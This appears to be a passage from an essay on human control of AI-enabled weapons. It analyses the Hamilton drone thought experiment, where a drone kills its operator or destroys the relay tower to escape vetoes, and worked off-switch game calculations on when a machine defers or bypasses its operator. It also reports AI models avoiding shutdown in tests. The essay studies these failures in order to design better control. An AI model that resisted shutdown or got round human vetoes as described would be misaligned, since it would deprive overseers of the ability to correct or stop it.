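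The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but we can still check whether a drone with these rewards would score more by attacking its operator.

### Why the scenario is coherent

Hamilton's drone learned by reinforcement, meaning that it tried out actions and shifted towards those that earned more points. The designers wanted it to destroy only the sites the operator approved, but they gave it points for destroying any site. Engineers call it reward misspecification when a reward leaves out part of what people want.

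Suppose the drone finds ten sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids three of them. Attacking the operator or the tower takes as long as attacking one site. The trainers later set a five-point penalty for killing the operator.

| What the drone does | Points before the penalty | Points after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks sites | 9 | 4 |
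| Destroys the tower, then attacks sites | 9 | 9 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice but doesn't apply to destroying the tower. The penalty also fails on a larger mission. With 40 sites, of which the operator forbids 12, obeying earns 28 points, while killing the operator earns 40 − 1 − 5 = 34.

These figures assume that the drone may fire without a reply from the operator. If it needs a "yes" for each strike, it can't score points when the operator is dead or the tower is broken. The story makes sense only if the human has a veto, or if the software can bypass the need for approval. The War Zone noticed this difficulty and asked whether the imagined system could rewrite its own parameters. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks, for instance with a geographic limit.

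A lock on the weapon that opens only with the operator's genuine approval would remove the reason to attack the operator. So would a heartbeat timer that disarms the weapon when the link is lost, provided the software can't reset the timer. Neither is a complete solution, because an enemy can jam the link, and a drone that needs approval can still earn more points by sending pictures that make the operator more likely to approve.

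*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason not to rely on penalties. It proves that no single reward can meet all five standard conditions for accepting human correction across a class of situations where the system can tamper with its rewards or shut down. It instead proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the software considers the task only after ruling out unsafe actions, and no number of missile sites could outweigh the operator's life.

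Military experts doubted the story from the start. Scharre told DefenseScoop, in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), that such software rarely surprises people by reaching a higher-level understanding and turning on its controller. More often, it takes its directions literally or finds a loophole in the reward. He gave the example of a Tetris-playing program that learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. This supports the thought experiment more than it undermines it, because the drone could also turn on its operator by exploiting a loophole, without any higher-level understanding.

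Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that the review under Directive 3000.09 would have caught anything like this. He is probably right about a drone that bombs its operator in a simulation, which is hard to miss. Testers could more easily overlook a drone that had learned to fly behind hills, where vetoes don't reach it, because they could mistake the behaviour for a radio problem.

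### Acting against intentions without having any

The drone does what its designers rewarded, so none of this is a malfunction. The scenario combines two of the four ways a system can depart from what people intended: a poor specification leads the drone to work against its operator.

We can test whether a machine works against its operator by changing what the operator does and seeing whether the machine's behaviour changes. The test doesn't require knowing whether the drone wanted its operator dead. Nor does it require answering General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who asked in 2016 how anyone would know "what is in the vehicle's mind", supposing that people could build a vehicle with a mind. If the operator approves all ten sites, the drone earns ten points by obeying and nine by destroying the tower first, so it leaves the tower alone. It attacks the tower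 only because the operator uses it to forbid strikes. The gun at Lohatla was not working against anyone in this sense, because it would have swung round whatever anyone wanted.

In this sense a machine can act against human intentions even if it has no mind. Whether the drone also has an intention of its own depends on how much the word requires, but engineers have to fix the same problem either way. They do have to treat it differently from a broken part. A new pin or an end-stop fixes a gun that swings by accident, but if engineers block one of the drone's ways round the veto, further training may produce another.

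Some writers think that nearly any goal gives a capable machine a reason to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine can have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes may be one of them. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when he asks, because the request changes what the dog prefers. Thorstad's objection is sound, and it identifies the flaw in Hamilton's drone, whose score gives no weight to the operator's request.

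### The off-switch game

Designers could try to give the machine a reason to heed a stop request by making it unsure of its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this idea with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A machine tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

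Take a munition that has found what may be a rocket launcher. Suppose that attacking is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because it is a launcher, and −20 with probability 0.2, because it is a crane. Switching off is worth 0. A perfect human allows the good attack and stops the bad one:

*act: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4*

*switch off: 0*

*defer to the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8*

Deferring is best, even though the munition is probably right about the target. If the human says no, the munition can infer that this is one of the bad cases, so obeying serves its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

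Real operators make mistakes. Suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the attack is good or bad:

*defer: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e*

This exceeds 4, the value of acting at once, only when *e* is below one third.

| Chance that the human is wrong | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
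| 1 in 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the human's answer is no better than a coin toss, so it gives the munition no information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Wrongly stopping good attacks reduces the value of deferring more than wrongly allowing bad ones does. If the operator makes the first mistake with probability *v* and the second with probability *m*, deferring is worth 8 − 8*v* − 4*m*. With an operator who never stops a good attack but reacts too late to 16 percent of the bad ones, deferring is still worth 7.36. With one who catches every bad attack but also stops 60 percent of the good ones, it is worth only 3.2, and the munition would do better by its own figures if it acted without asking. Telling operators to stop first and diagnose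 afterwards gives them more time to save the crane driver, but it could therefore also give this kind of machine a reason to bypass them.

The model also includes no penalty for waiting. On a battlefield, the launcher may drive away, or jamming may block the reply. If the munition holds its fire when no answer comes, deferring is worth 8 times the chance that an answer arrives in time. If that chance is below 50 percent, acting at once is worth more. A machine that defers reliably on a test range might therefore stop deferring where jamming is heavy.

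### When the machine has no reason to defer

The incentive to defer shrinks as the munition becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that it has found a launcher, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. If the munition is completely certain, deferring can never be better, and any chance of human error makes it worse.

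Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a similar case with a software assistant that is 90 percent sure its user will like a hotel. The assistant books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer from the user exceeds about 1.2 percent. Neth accepts that overruling a confused human can look reasonable if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable, but points out that designers may find it as hard to specify those beliefs as to specify the right reward, a difficulty the game was meant to spare them.

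Whether the munition obeys depends as much on the values its designers chose before launch as on the probabilities. If they rate hitting the crane driver at −100 instead of −20, acting without asking is worth 8 − 20 = −12, and the munition never does it.

Designers can also get the machine's model of human preferences wrong. Suppose a programmer omits a minus sign, so that the munition counts hitting the crane as +20. It calculates that acting is worth 8 + 4 = 12 and deferring is worth 8, so it ignores the operator. Its uncertainty about whether the target is a lorry or a crane doesn't make it defer, because it rates hitting either one as good.

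Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses an error of this kind. In his example, the software has a 10 percent chance of containing the error, and half of the faulty systems cause a loss of 50 units. The average loss of 2.5 units is larger than anything the human can gain, whatever orders the human gives. If engineers hard-code the shutdown, so that the system obeys regardless of its calculations, the human can gain an average of 0.9 units. But this benefit disappears if the system can avoid situations where the shutdown button works, as Hamilton's drone did by destroying the tower.

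Another approach is to compensate the system for the points it loses by stopping. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this indifference. If Hamilton's drone also got a point for each site that the operator forbade, obeying would earn ten points and destroying the tower would earn nine. But if destroying the tower meant that the drone no longer had to wait for replies, it might have time for two extra sites and earn eleven. Carey shows that even a trivial gain of this kind can defeat a simple version of the method. He concludes that the theorems about deferring are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

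A third difficulty arises even when the machine has the right objective and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where each knows something the other doesn't. In its example, an assistant can tell whether a piece of code is old or new, but only the user knows which operating system the computer runs. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best joint policy therefore bypasses the human some of the time.

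A drone and its operator often each have information the other lacks. The drone's camera shows the lorry, while the operator has heard from a scout that it belongs to a building firm. If one can share all its information with the other, the other can safely make the decision, which is a good reason to send operators everything the drone has detected. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication between the two, made the machine defer less. Designers would have to check how a better display affects the machine as well as the operator.

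### From AI models to weapons in use

Thorstad reports that in tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading AI models avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, though clearer instructions usually reduced this behaviour and sometimes eliminated it. He warns against inferring much about catastrophes from these results, because the most comprehensive study involved no significant harm.

The results have little bearing on the weapons in use today, because the software in a ship's gun or a drone with terminal guidance doesn't choose between plans according to whether an operator might interrupt them. When nobody can stop such a weapon, it is probably because the operator acted too late, the link broke or the weapon has no receiver.

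The results would matter much more for a weapon whose software planned a whole mission, especially if the software also chose the route and managed the radio. The weapon could lose contact because an enemy jammed it or because its software picked a route with poor reception, and its operators might not be able to tell which. A separate cut-off that disarms the weapon when contact ends would work in both cases, as long as the planning software had no access to the cut-off.
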